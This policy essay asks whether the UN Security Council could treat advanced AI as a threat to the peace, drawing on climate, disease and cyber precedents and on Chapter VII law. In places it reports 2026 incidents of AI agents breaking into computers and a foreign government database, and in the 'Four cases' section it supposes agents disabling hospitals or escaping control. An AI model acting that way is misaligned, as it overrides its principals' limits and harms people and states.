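França Danese did not say what harm securitisation might do, but it could make AI harder to obtain for civilian use. Governments guard security technology and restrict its export. If they came to see AI chiefly as a weapon, a hospital in a poor country might find it harder to get a system that reads X-rays, because the same chips can run a system that selects military targets. The Council's fifteen members, five of which have a veto, would also have more say over a technology used around the world.

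He still saw a role for the Council. He predicted "with certainty" that armed forces would use AI, and thought the Council should stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents. Brazil's objection cannot have stopped a text after 2023, because Brazil's term on the Council ended that December, but other members have shared its caution.

Switzerland spoke next and wanted the Council to do more. Its ambassador, Baeriswyl, said the Council had "a responsibility to proactively monitor developments around AI" and any threat they might pose to peace. She wanted the Council to anticipate risks and opportunities, and to encourage the UN's staff and peace missions to use AI responsibly. Malta also saw an "important anticipatory role" for the Council, and Albania thought the Council had a role in monitoring and assessing the risks.

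This answers part of Brazil's objection. Monitoring AI does not turn it into a weapon or stop the General Assembly from dealing with it, and the Council can hardly prepare for an incident without first learning about the technology. The accidents of 2026 strengthen the Swiss case. The systems involved were civilian products, as Brazil would have expected, but one of them entered a foreign government's database.

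Brazil's argument is stronger against the Council making rules for AI than against the Council monitoring it. If the Council set rules for how companies build or sell AI, it would be deciding a great deal about medicine, education and trade in the name of security. Baeriswyl seems to have partly accepted this, since she wanted the Assembly to lead on the legal framework. Switzerland later tried to include a promise to anticipate risks in the Council's statement on science, but the members deleted the word "anticipate".

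### Doubt about what a text would do

No member said in the Council's 2023 debate that a text on AI would be pointless, so the evidence for this explanation comes from what members have done. In October 2024 they accepted general language about science but removed the lines that would have assigned anyone a task. Security Council Report expects the same difficulty with any future text on AI. A sponsor may therefore have to choose between a text that members will adopt but that changes little and a useful one that they will not adopt.

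Members can also get some of what they want without a text. They need no resolution or presidential statement to hold more briefings or to set up an informal expert group like the one that first met in November 2026.

In 2022 the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee decided to work on guidance about terrorists' use of new technologies. It agreed on non-binding principles for drones in 2023 and for financial technology in January 2025, but by March 2026 it had adopted none for the internet and related technologies. Security Council Report suggests that the first two were easier partly because other international bodies already had well-developed standards for drones and terrorist financing. Frontier AI has few agreed standards of this kind, so anyone drafting a Council text on it would have little to borrow.

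The delay is not unusual for a resolution. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first resolution on them in 2013. But it issued six presidential statements on small arms between 1999 and 2007, and it has issued none on AI in more than three years.

Even a weak statement could be useful, because diplomats like to reuse wording that members have already accepted. If it recognised that international law applies to military AI, the next drafter could start from that sentence. A request for a yearly report from the Secretary-General would do more, since members would have to return to the subject no matter who held the presidency.

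## How did climate, disease and cyber reach the Council?

The Council has discussed climate change for nineteen years without adopting a resolution on it, but took only six months to adopt one on HIV/AIDS. Both subjects, like cybersecurity, reached the Council much as AI did, when a government used a meeting to raise a danger that did not look like a war. How far each one got depended less on the size of the danger than on who seemed responsible for it and what members feared a text might lead to.

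### Climate, from debate to veto

Britain used its Council presidency to introduce climate change in April 2007, as it later did with AI. Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, said that floods, famine and failed crops could drive people from their homes and leave them competing for food, water and energy. She added that the Council did not mean to pre-empt other UN bodies.

Many of the more than 50 speakers in the Council's first climate debate, in 2007, thought it was overstepping its role. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) records China's view that the Council had no professional competence on climate and too few members to make widely acceptable decisions. Pakistan, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly. But other developing countries wanted the Council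 involved. Papua New Guinea said on behalf of the Pacific islands that climate change threatened them as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. It asked the Council to keep the subject under continuous review and to leave climate treaty negotiations to others.

In July 2011 Germany organised a second debate, and this time the Council adopted a presidential statement. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, had asked the Council to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security, and to start by having a special representative appointed. The statement, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011), expresses concern only that "possible adverse effects" of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate" existing dangers. An analysis on ReliefWeb highlights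 these qualifiers.

In one useful part of the statement, the Council asked the Secretary-General to include information on climate in his reports wherever it was driving a conflict or hindering a UN mission. Supporters of the 2024 statement on science tried and failed to get a similar request for scientific advances.

Climate then entered the Council's work one country at a time. Members recognised its destabilising effects in resolutions on the Lake Chad Basin, Mali and Darfur, and PBS also lists Iraq. By January 2026, the work of eleven UN missions reflected the subject, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026). Climate wording in a country resolution is easier to accept because that country is already on the agenda, and mentioning its droughts does not add any others.

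Supporters also wanted a resolution on climate and security in general. Germany proposed one in 2020 that would have created a UN envoy on the subject, but dropped it in July after the United States said it would veto it, according to Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020). Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021, when the United States had a new president who supported the idea.

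### The vote of December 2021

The Irish and Nigerien draft asked the Secretary-General to report by December 2023 on what climate change meant for the security of countries on the Council's agenda, and asked UN missions to pay attention to climate risks where they worked, according to Planetary Security Initiative's *First-of-its-kind UNSC resolution on climate security vetoed by Russia* (2021). It would not have limited any country's emissions. In the debate, Ireland described the draft as a response to climate risks in conflicts the Council already handled, "no more, no less", according to the UN Security Council record.

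On 13 December 2021 twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The Russian vote was a veto. The draft had 113 co-sponsors among the UN's 193 members, and the Russian ambassador pointed out that 80 had not joined them. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarises the reasons that the three gave:

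- *Russia* said that the draft distracted from the real causes of conflict, which differ from country to country, and that climate belonged in the UN's climate treaty talks. It offered an alternative text about the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.
- *India* objected to handing the subject to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. It suspected rich states of changing the forum to avoid paying what they owed in climate finance, and asked them for $1 trillion.
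- *China* thought food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources likelier to cause conflict. It warned against securitising climate and preferred to continue country by country.

The three had also objected to holding the vote, according to Crisis Group. Other members had warned China that voting against the draft could hurt its image as a leader in climate diplomacy, which may explain its abstention. Kenya voted for the draft but had declined to co-sponsor it because it saw profound risks in passing such a text without broad agreement.

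Russia worried most about the texts that might follow. The Wire reports that its ambassador feared the draft would lead to "putting any country on the Council's agenda under the climate pretext". Nothing in the draft did this, but the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI judged that its main purpose was symbolic, to establish climate on the Council's agenda as an earlier resolution had done for women, peace and security. Sponsors and opponents therefore both understood the draft as a precedent.

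Research published by Columbia SIPA, a school of public affairs in New York, gives India's suspicion some support as well. It found that permanent members, whose power would grow with a wider Council mandate, mention climate change as a security issue in UN debates more often than the countries it threatens do. This does not make the threatened countries' own requests less sincere. The Pacific islands had been asking for the Council's attention since 2007.

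### Climate since the veto

The United States has changed sides again. In 2021 its ambassador said Russia had let the world down, but in November 2025 its representative told a Council meeting on climate and conflict that the UN should go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. Russia still rejected the subject, and China still wanted to take it case by case. Denmark's government is among the strongest supporters of Council work on climate, but two months after the meeting the Danish institute advised against pursuing a general resolution. It recommended protecting the wording already in mission mandates and, in some contexts, writing "floods" or "droughts" instead of "climate change".

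The General Assembly passed a climate resolution from the Pacific state of Vanuatu in May 2026 by 141 votes to eight, with the United States and Russia among the eight (Frazin, *UN Affirms Responsibility To Mitigate Climate Change; US Votes Against*, 2026). The climate treaty talks, which opponents of the 2021 draft had called the proper forum, collapsed in November 2026 without an overarching deal, according to *UN climate meltdown raises new doubts about talks* (Geman, 2026). The collapse weakens the argument that the subject was already being handled well elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the Council would have done better.

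### Three resolutions on disease

The Council first considered HIV/AIDS in January 2000, when the United States held the Council's presidency, and unanimously adopted a US-drafted resolution on 17 July. Several members that supported the resolution doubted that the subject belonged to the Council. According to a United Nations (2000) press release, Namibia said the subject did not fall directly within the Council's purview, Britain said the Council did not have primary responsibility for it, and Ukraine said the General Assembly should play the central role.

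Whatever members thought about the Council's role in public health, they could vote for the draft because it dealt largely with peacekeepers. The Council sends soldiers to countries with high infection rates, where they can catch the virus or spread it. Members could hardly deny that the Council was responsible for the health of its own missions.

Ebola was a much faster emergency. By September 2014, cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to the Secretary-General on 29 August to ask for a coordinated international response, partly because other countries' travel and trade restrictions were damaging their economies. On 18 September a health worker in Liberia told the Council by video link that people were sitting at the gates of his treatment centre, begging for their lives. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution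 2177 that afternoon. The resolution had a record 134 co-sponsors, according to The Global Observatory.

The Council responded more slowly to COVID-19, though it was a larger emergency. On 23 March 2020 Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that people could fight the disease. The Council took 100 days to endorse the appeal. Crisis Group attributes the delay mainly to a dispute between the United States and China. The United States at first demanded that any text refer to the "Wuhan virus", and after President Trump suspended funding to the World Health Organization (WHO) in April, it refused to accept any mention of the WHO. China wanted no criticism of its handling of the outbreak and saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO. In May, diplomats from the two countries were ready to accept an indirect reference to the organization, but Washington rejected the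 deal.

France and Tunisia eventually found wording that all fifteen members voted for. The text of Resolution 2532, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020), does not name the WHO or mention where the virus came from. It cites a General Assembly resolution on the pandemic, apparently as an indirect reference to the WHO.

The Council described the danger differently in each resolution:

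| Resolution | Exact finding | What the Council wanted from states |
|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000), HIV/AIDS | The pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | Consider voluntary testing and counselling for peacekeeping troops; develop long-term national strategies |
| 2177 (2014), Ebola | The outbreak's "unprecedented extent" in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Lift travel and border restrictions; send medical staff, field hospitals and supplies; follow WHO recommendations |
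| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | The pandemic's "unprecedented extent" is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Stop fighting in all situations on the Council's agenda; observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |

The Council's wording on HIV/AIDS is conditional (UN Security Council, 2000). Its Ebola finding is the strongest of the three, though lawyers disagree about its legal meaning. In the paragraphs after that finding, the Council only "encourages", "urges" and "calls on" states to act, and it uses "decides" once, to say that it will remain seized of the matter. It applied the gravest language available for a disease to three countries without placing a clear new duty on any other country.

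The COVID-19 resolution "demands" a ceasefire, but according to ESIL's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, this was legally only a recommendation. Pobjie's *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* (2021) argues that the Council can bind states in such cases without finding a threat to the peace. By August 2020 only one warring party, a Colombian rebel group, had cited the resolution in offering to stop fighting, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Several permanent members had insisted on an exception for operations against terrorist groups.

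The Ebola resolution probably did more good, because it supported work already under way. The UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with transport, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had decided to set up an emergency health mission. The United States was leading the international effort, with China's cooperation. In 2020 no major power led a comparable effort, and the UN had few or no people in countries hit early, such as Italy and Iran.

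The Council returned to Ebola in 2018, during an outbreak in a war zone in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In February 2021 it returned to COVID-19 and asked for ceasefires so that health workers could vaccinate people. But governments write rules about disease elsewhere. They negotiated a general agreement on pandemics in the WHO, whose members adopted it in May 2025.

### Cyber, and why the Assembly still writes the norms

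Council members first discussed cybersecurity informally. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, Senegal and Spain hosted an Arria-formula meeting in November 2016. Estonia hosted another in May 2020. By then, Estonia had joined the United States and Britain in raising a cyberattack on Georgia, which the three blamed on Russian military intelligence. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cyber stability and international security* calls this the first time the Council formally discussed specific cyber operations.

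The Council then held its first formal debate on cybersecurity as a whole on 29 June 2021, chaired by the Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas. Security Council Report's *June 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) grouped the subject with other newer themes, including climate, pandemics and hunger. Estonia was careful about the Council's role, presenting the debate in its concept note (UN Security Council, 2021) as a chance for states to reaffirm existing law and norms, without suggesting that the Council should write new ones.

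Even so, the two most important speakers disagreed about the norms. The American ambassador wanted states to respect the existing framework, while her Russian counterpart wanted a new treaty, according to *U.S., Russia at Odds as UN Council Confronts Threat of Cyberattacks* (Rater, 2021). The framework consists of international law, voluntary norms such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and measures to build trust and skills. All UN members had reaffirmed it a few months earlier in an Assembly working group. Estonia then tried and failed to secure a presidential statement, partly because members disagreed about how international law applies.

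South Korea held another open debate in June 2024, with nearly 70 speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Conclusions on the UN Security Council’s open debate on cybersecurity*. Members have also met on commercial spyware and on ransomware attacks against hospitals. But in 2025 the General Assembly made its own cyber talks permanent, replacing a series of temporary groups with what the Stimson Center calls a "Global Mechanism". A UN convention on cybercrime opened for signature the same year.

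The Assembly has kept this work both out of habit and because the Council cannot impose a norm on a country that has a veto. A norm against attacking power stations is useful only if the states with the best hackers accept it, and those states include permanent members. The Assembly's talks produce voluntary rules that nobody enforces, but a permanent member can agree to them without giving its rivals a means of enforcing them, and the many smaller states that suffer attacks get a say in the wording.

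The Council still deals with cyberattacks when they are part of a crisis. In January 2026 it held an emergency meeting on an American military operation in Venezuela. The Stimson Center notes that cyber operations reportedly played a supporting role in that operation. The United States could veto any Council text about it.

### What the successful cases had in common

Four conditions seem to have helped a subject move from discussion to an adopted text: an emergency that everyone could see, a request from the countries affected, a modest text (one that would require little of states), and a danger that did not come from a permanent member. The scores are judgements.

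| Case | Visible emergency | Request from affected states | Modest text | No permanent member as source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Yes, but slow | Partly | Yes | Yes | Adopted unanimously |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted unanimously |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No, the appeal came from Guterres | Partly | No, in American eyes | Adopted after 100 days |
| Climate, 2021 | In some regions | Yes | Yes | No | Vetoed |
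| Cyber, 2021 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Statement abandoned |
| AI, December 2026 | Partly | No | No known draft | No | No text |

The last condition fits the results best. The Council acted without a serious fight only when no permanent member was accused of causing the problem. A modest text was not enough on climate or cyber, nor was a request from affected states when the Pacific islands made one. However, there are too few cases to separate the conditions properly, and the Council adopted its climate statement in 2011 even though permanent members were among the world's largest emitters.

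The climate veto suggests there may also be a fifth condition, that the threat is limited in time and scope. Members could call Ebola a threat in September 2014 without taking a view on every future disease, because the finding applied to one "unprecedented" outbreak that would end. Climate change has no end date and affects every country, so Russia could see even a text that ordered very little as the start of something very large. A general resolution on AI would have the same problem.

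### How AI scores

*A visible emergency.* The accidents of 2026 were serious enough to prompt a Council meeting, but they harmed the public much less than an epidemic does. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers and a government's health statistics, but the public did not see people dying outside a hospital. A partial score seems fair, because the accidents did not make it embarrassing to oppose a text.

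No group of affected states has yet asked the Council to act on AI, as the three West African presidents did on Ebola, or even as the Pacific islands did on climate. Australia did not ask the Council to act on the intrusion into its database. France called the September meeting out of concern rather than as a victim. Developing countries have mostly asked the Council for access to AI and help using it.

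A sponsor could meet the condition of a modest text now, since any government can draft one. The climate case suggests that the text would also have to be modest about the future, for example by dealing with one kind of incident instead of AI as a whole.

AI does worst on the condition that no permanent member be the source of the problem. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and an accident at one of them would put its government in roughly China's position in early 2020. China did not want a pandemic, but it still fought over wording that might imply blame.

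COVID-19 also offers some encouragement, since China and the United States were eventually able to vote for the same text once it contained nothing about the origin of the virus. A resolution on an AI accident might likewise pass if it offered help to the victims and didn't name the company. It would then contain little about how to prevent the next accident, since prevention depends on knowing the cause.

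### Where the comparison breaks down

The countries hit by Ebola lacked clinics and doctors, and other countries had them to spare, so the Council could help by asking for donations. If an AI agent shut down a country's hospitals, that country would need records of what the agent did and the cooperation of whoever could switch it off. A foreign company and its government would probably control both. An appeal for generosity would work less well in this case, because it would ask them to hand over confidential evidence that might be used against them.

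In 2014 the Council also had a specialised agency to support, so it could tell states to follow the WHO's recommendations without writing medical advice itself. The Scientific Panel on AI can assess evidence, but it has no emergency staff and no agreed procedures that the Council could endorse for responding to an AI accident.

The comparison with climate is more favourable to AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so any country might imagine itself as a future target of the Council. But few countries build frontier AI, so most governments could support a text on its dangers without fearing for an industry of their own. Opponents of the climate draft who said the subject belonged elsewhere could also point to a treaty that nearly every state had joined, and frontier AI has no such treaty. The United States or China could still veto a text on AI, but these two differences together might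 make a veto harder to explain.

The Council has found it harder to agree since the Ebola vote. In 2014 its members agreed on Ebola despite their disputes over Syria and Ukraine. By August 2026 they had gone eight months without agreeing on who should chair the Council's committees, the longest such delay in its history, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026). On 5 December they had still not chosen a successor to Guterres, whose term ends that month. He blamed divisions among the major powers and called the Council "paralysed", according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

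An AI emergency might also move too fast for the Council. The Council had almost three weeks to answer the West African presidents' letter about Ebola, whereas the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was over in five days. If a much worse AI accident moved as quickly, the kind of visible emergency that persuaded members to act on Ebola might come too late, and they would need to have agreed on a response beforehand. The Council has set general duties in advance for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but never for disease, climate or computers.

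## Could AI legally count as a "threat to the peace"?

The Council's power to order sanctions and force comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. The chapter opens with Article 39, under which the Council can find a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter defines none of these terms. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, confirms that the Council must make one of these findings before it takes any enforcement measure.

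*Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a study of cyberattacks, explains that the three findings the Council can make differ mainly in severity. An *act of aggression* is the gravest, and usually means a serious use of military force by one state against another. A *breach of the peace* means that peaceful relations have already broken down. The Council has seldom found one, and only after fighting, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Council can find a *threat to the peace* before any fighting, and this gives it the same powers as the other two findings. A government that wanted the Council to act on AI would therefore have little reason to argue for either of the others.

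### From invasions to terrorism

The UN's founders were thinking mainly of attacks by one state on another, but the Council soon treated civil wars as threats to the peace too. It did so for the Congo in the early 1960s and for Liberia and Somalia around 1990.

On 31 January 1992, the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In a statement, the leaders declared that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. But in the next sentence they left these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". Supporters of a broad mandate often cite the first sentence, but anyone who uses it to bring AI before the Council also has to account for the second.

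The leaders called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and committed the Council's members to preventing the spread of technology "related to the research for or production of such weapons". An AI system that can help design a pathogen arguably fits that description, though the leaders did not have AI in mind.

The leaders expressed only "deep concern" about terrorism, but within two months the Council went further, finding in Resolution 748 that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions was a threat to the peace. That finding concerned one government, but after the attacks of September 2001 the Council described any act of international terrorism as a threat, whoever committed it. In 2004 it adopted a general resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from armed groups. By then its findings covered whole categories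 of danger, and a general resolution on AI would need a finding of that kind.

De Souza Dias also lists piracy, arms trafficking, drug trafficking and food crises among the threats the Council has recognised. The list somewhat overstates the Council's findings. In its resolutions on piracy off Somalia, for example, the Council found that the situation in Somalia was the threat and that the attacks made it worse. The sponsor of a draft resolution on AI could similarly describe AI as aggravating a conflict already on the Council's agenda.

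### Who can review a finding?

In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person tried there, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The appeal judges therefore had to decide whether their own court was lawful.

In October 1995, the appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that they could examine whether the Security Council had lawfully created the tribunal, because they had to know whether they had authority over Tadić. They claimed no general power to review the Council. They held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, but not an unlimited one. They called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than aggression, and required only that a finding stay within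 the purposes and principles of the Charter.

The judges did not define that limit and did not need to, because there was a war in Yugoslavia and Tadić had stopped contesting the finding itself. Judge Li thought his colleagues had already gone too far. In a separate opinion published by the ICTY, he wrote that judges "trained only in law" were "really ignorant" of such political questions, and that reviewing the Council's decision was imprudent and worthless.

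The International Court of Justice had been more cautious three years earlier. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the United States and Britain later demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya replied that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against civil aviation, allowed it to prosecute the men itself. In March 1992 Libya asked the Court to stop the United States from coercing it. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which required Libya to meet the American and British demands and ordered sanctions from 15 April.

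The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) records Libya's complaint that the Council had used its Chapter VII power "simply as a pretext" to avoid applying the treaty. On 14 April, the day before the sanctions began, the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, that this duty prevails over their other treaties, and that on a first look the duty covered Resolution 748. The Court expressly left the resolution's final legal effect for later, but never returned to the question because the parties ended the case in 2003.

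Lawyers have disagreed ever since about what the order implies. Franck reads the Court as quietly assuming that it could review a Chapter VII decision, and then siding with the Council. That reading infers a lot from a few paragraphs, since a court can treat a decision as binding in a preliminary ruling without claiming the power to strike it down.

No court is likely to block a Council finding that AI threatens the peace before it is made. A company whose money a government had frozen might challenge the finding in a later lawsuit, much as Tadić did at his trial, and judges might ask whether it was a pretext, for example for holding back a rival's industry. But they would probably defer to the Council on whether the danger was real. A court also could not order the Council to make a finding, however strong the evidence.

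### The objection from domestic affairs

If the Security Council finds a threat to the peace and orders enforcement measures under Chapter VII, a government's objection that a company's laboratory work on its territory is a domestic matter fails in law. Article 2(7) of the Charter gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but adds that this principle "shall not prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII" (United Nations, 2016).

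The Tadić judges pointed out that the exception does not cover provisional measures under Article 40, which the Council uses to try to keep a situation from changing while it decides what to do. An instruction to pause a training run for ninety days would closely resemble a provisional measure. To be sure the exception applied, the Council would have to order the pause as an enforcement measure under Article 41, which covers sanctions and other steps short of force.

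It could also deny that the training was essentially domestic. A system that can reach other countries' computers concerns those countries too, not only the one where its developer has an office. This became harder to dispute after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database from abroad.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for counting AI as a threat to the peace rests on three premises:

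1. The Council may act on a danger before it has caused harm.
2. The danger need not come from a state.
3. Some uses of AI are dangerous enough to threaten the peace.

If all three are true, the Council may make a finding about those uses. Each has a serious objection to answer.

The Charter supports acting before harm occurs. The first purpose it sets for the United Nations includes the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace", and the Council could prevent very little if it had to wait for deaths. Security Council Report adds that the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only once people use it widely, and by then they may be harder to contain.

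The best reply is that Article 39 requires the Council to determine the *existence* of a threat, and a mere possibility seems to fall short of that. De Souza Dias takes the term to imply imminence. On this reading, an unbuilt system that might escape control in ten years is not yet a threat. If it were, the Council could claim authority over almost any branch of science.

The Council's practice has been looser than this. It called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat without suggesting that a particular attack was imminent. But such weapons existed, and people had used them. The premise therefore seems safe where the danger has some basis in the present, such as a working system or a known plot, but it becomes weaker the more it depends on a forecast.

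The second premise, that a threat to the peace does not require a hostile state, is supported by the Council's treatment of terrorism and of Ebola, which had no culprit. A critic can answer that the Council's powers depend on there being someone who can give in to pressure. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that the Council's designers had in mind identifiable actors and conduct that could be attributed to them. An AI agent cannot comply with a resolution, and investigators may never learn who released the agent.

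The lack of a culprit may limit what a finding of a threat to the peace would achieve, but it doesn't make the finding unlawful. Article 39 doesn't require a culprit, and the Council can address its orders to all states, including those that did nothing wrong. The law of state responsibility is much stricter. It generally holds a state responsible for a private group's act only if the state had effective control over that act. That rule helps determine who is to blame, which is a separate question from whether peace is in danger.

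*Whether AI is dangerous enough.* De Souza Dias has little doubt that cyberattacks on hospitals and other vital services could, at least in theory, threaten the peace, because of their effects on people's lives and health. She also names NotPetya as a possible example. This malicious software hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks in 2017 and shut down the automatic sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so staff had to monitor radiation by hand. If such an attack qualifies when people carry it out, it should also qualify when AI agents do.

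Sceptics answer that the attack would be the threat and AI only the means. According to Security Council Report, lawyers widely regard the Charter as technology-neutral. Its rules on peace and security depend on the effects of an act, whatever the tool. This lets the Council deal with AI without amending the Charter, but it also means that AI has no special legal standing and is no more a threat to the peace in itself than chemistry is.

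This objection seems right about a finding that AI in general is a threat, but it does not apply to a finding about a particular use of AI or about AI systems with a particular dangerous ability. Similarly, the Council can call the spread of chemical weapons a threat without condemning chemists.

De Souza Dias finds that the Council's practice seems to require at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm to people, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have failed that test, since it affected computers and data and hurt nobody physically. She thinks the Council might one day count serious economic or other non-physical harm if it badly damaged relations between states. So far that is a prediction about the law, and a government that relied on it would be asking the Council to go beyond its past practice.

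### Four cases

The easiest case is an armed group using an AI system to make a pathogen. The Council has already called both terrorism and the spread of biological weapons threats to the peace, and it would not have to wait for a release, because the group's project is itself the danger. The AI system would matter little to the legal argument unless the Council went further and found that the public availability of such systems was a threat, even in the hands of people who had done nothing wrong. The 1992 commitment on weapons technology would help support that finding, but the Council would need evidence that the systems gave real help towards a weapon.

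In the second case, an AI agent disables hospitals in another country without anyone directing it. The Council can still find a threat to the peace when there is no culprit, as it did with Ebola. The scale of the disruption and how long it lasts matter more. If three hospitals lose access to their records for an afternoon, police and insurers can handle it. If a national health service stops working for weeks and patients die, the material harm is clear, and de Souza Dias's reasoning about attacks on health care fully applies.

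An AI agent may do its damage within hours and be shut down before the Council acts. A critic could then argue that no threat remains. The Council could reply that copies might still be running, or that the victim state believed it was under attack and might retaliate. The second reply is perhaps stronger, because the danger of accidental war is close to what the drafters of Article 39 had in mind.

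Even without a finding under Article 39, the two governments might have a dispute that the Council could take up under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement. De Souza Dias makes this point about the SolarWinds hack, which the United States blamed on Russia and Russia denied. Even if Russia had no part in it, the two could still have disagreed over whether Russia had failed to stop others from using its territory. A country harmed by a runaway agent could make a similar complaint against the country where the developer trained it. The harmed country would probably have to show that the other government knew of the danger, which may be difficult if even the developer did not know.

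The third case is AI that picks targets in a war already under way. The Council hardly needs to decide whether the AI itself is a threat, because the war is already a threat to the peace or a breach of it. By the time of Tadić, this was settled practice even for civil wars. The Council could note that the software makes the war worse, as it did with piracy in the case of Somalia. A separate finding that AI targeting threatens the peace would be harder to defend, because an army can use such software lawfully or unlawfully, and humanitarian law already determines which uses are lawful. According to the UN Security Council record, Guterres told the Council in December 2024 that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds" for military AI. If weapons tested in one war then spread to others, that might support a broader finding, much as the trade in small arms has.

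The hardest case is a company training a system that its own scientists think may escape control. Nobody has been hurt, nobody intends harm, and the work is taking place in one country. Imminence is the main difficulty. The scientists' belief is better evidence than an outsider's, but "may" could mean one chance in three or one in ten thousand. Article 39 sets no minimum probability. A reasonable Council would presumably accept a lower probability for a catastrophe than for a local accident, and would want to know how soon the danger could arise, whether it would cross borders, and whether other experts who had examined the system agreed.

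The Council has enough discretion to find that AI is a threat to the peace, and it is hard to imagine a court overturning that finding. But this would make the finding lawful only in a weak sense, because governments that respected the Charter could still argue in good faith that the Council had acted on a fear rather than an actual threat.

A different argument for the fourth case avoids most of these problems. If a rival government learned of the training run and threatened to attack the data centre, the dispute between the two states would be a traditional threat to the peace, and the Council could act on it without deciding whether the scientists were right. Such a threat is plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that no agreement can stop a party from taking the protective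 action it thinks its security requires.

### What members would vote for

A permanent member can veto a finding of a threat, so the outcome in each case depends on politics as well as law. The table gives a judgement of each case, on the assumption that most frontier developers remain American or Chinese.

| Case | Who might cast a veto | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group making a pathogen | A permanent member that supports the group | Adopted, if the text does not blame the AI system's developer |
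| Agent disabling hospitals | The developer's government, if it is a permanent member | Possible, if many people have died and the text names no company |
| AI targeting in a war | Any permanent member that is fighting or arming a side | Vetoed for Gaza or Ukraine; possible for a war that matters less to all five |
| Training a system that may escape control | The United States or China | Vetoed, or never put to a vote |

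AI targeting best shows the gap between law and politics. The Council already has a legal basis for action, but it makes no difference in the wars that members have discussed most. In the pathogen case, by contrast, members might adopt a text so readily that they never ask how far its wording about AI goes.

In the hospital case, the choice between Chapters VI and VII would affect who could vote. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, although members have rarely insisted on it. Chapter VII has no such rule, so if an American company's agent had shut down the hospitals, the United States could lawfully veto a finding that the agent threatened the peace.

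Members can also agree on the facts but disagree about the finding. A government may accept that an AI accident was terrible and still refuse to call it a threat to the peace, because the phrase opens the way to sanctions and force and because other members will quote it later. Russia raised this kind of objection to the 2021 climate draft, even though the draft contained no Chapter VII measures.

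A treaty might make the training case easier to argue. Under the 2025 draft, a party that suspected another of breaking the limits on AI development could complain to an executive council, which could recommend remedies and refer the matter to the Security Council. This procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Security Council members would then vote on whether a state had broken a rule it had accepted, which inspectors can help establish, rather than on how much weight to give the concerns of a group of scientists. A permanent member accused of the breach would still have its veto.

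## What could a binding resolution on advanced AI require?

Once the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order anything from a temporary pause to the use of force. It has usually directed such orders at one country at a time, but in 2001 and 2004 it ordered all governments to change their laws. Those two resolutions are the closest models for a binding resolution on AI.

### How an order reaches a company

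Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 this duty prevails over their obligations under any other international agreement. If a trade treaty guarantees a country the right to buy AI chips from its neighbour, and the Council then bans the sale, the neighbour must obey the Council and the buyer cannot use the treaty to demand the chips.

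These articles bind governments, so the Council would normally reach an AI company through national law. If the Council wanted developers to guard their software, it would order states to require this, and each state would need its own statute and regulator. The Council can also put a company or a person on a sanctions list, but a bank freezes the money because its own country's law requires it to.

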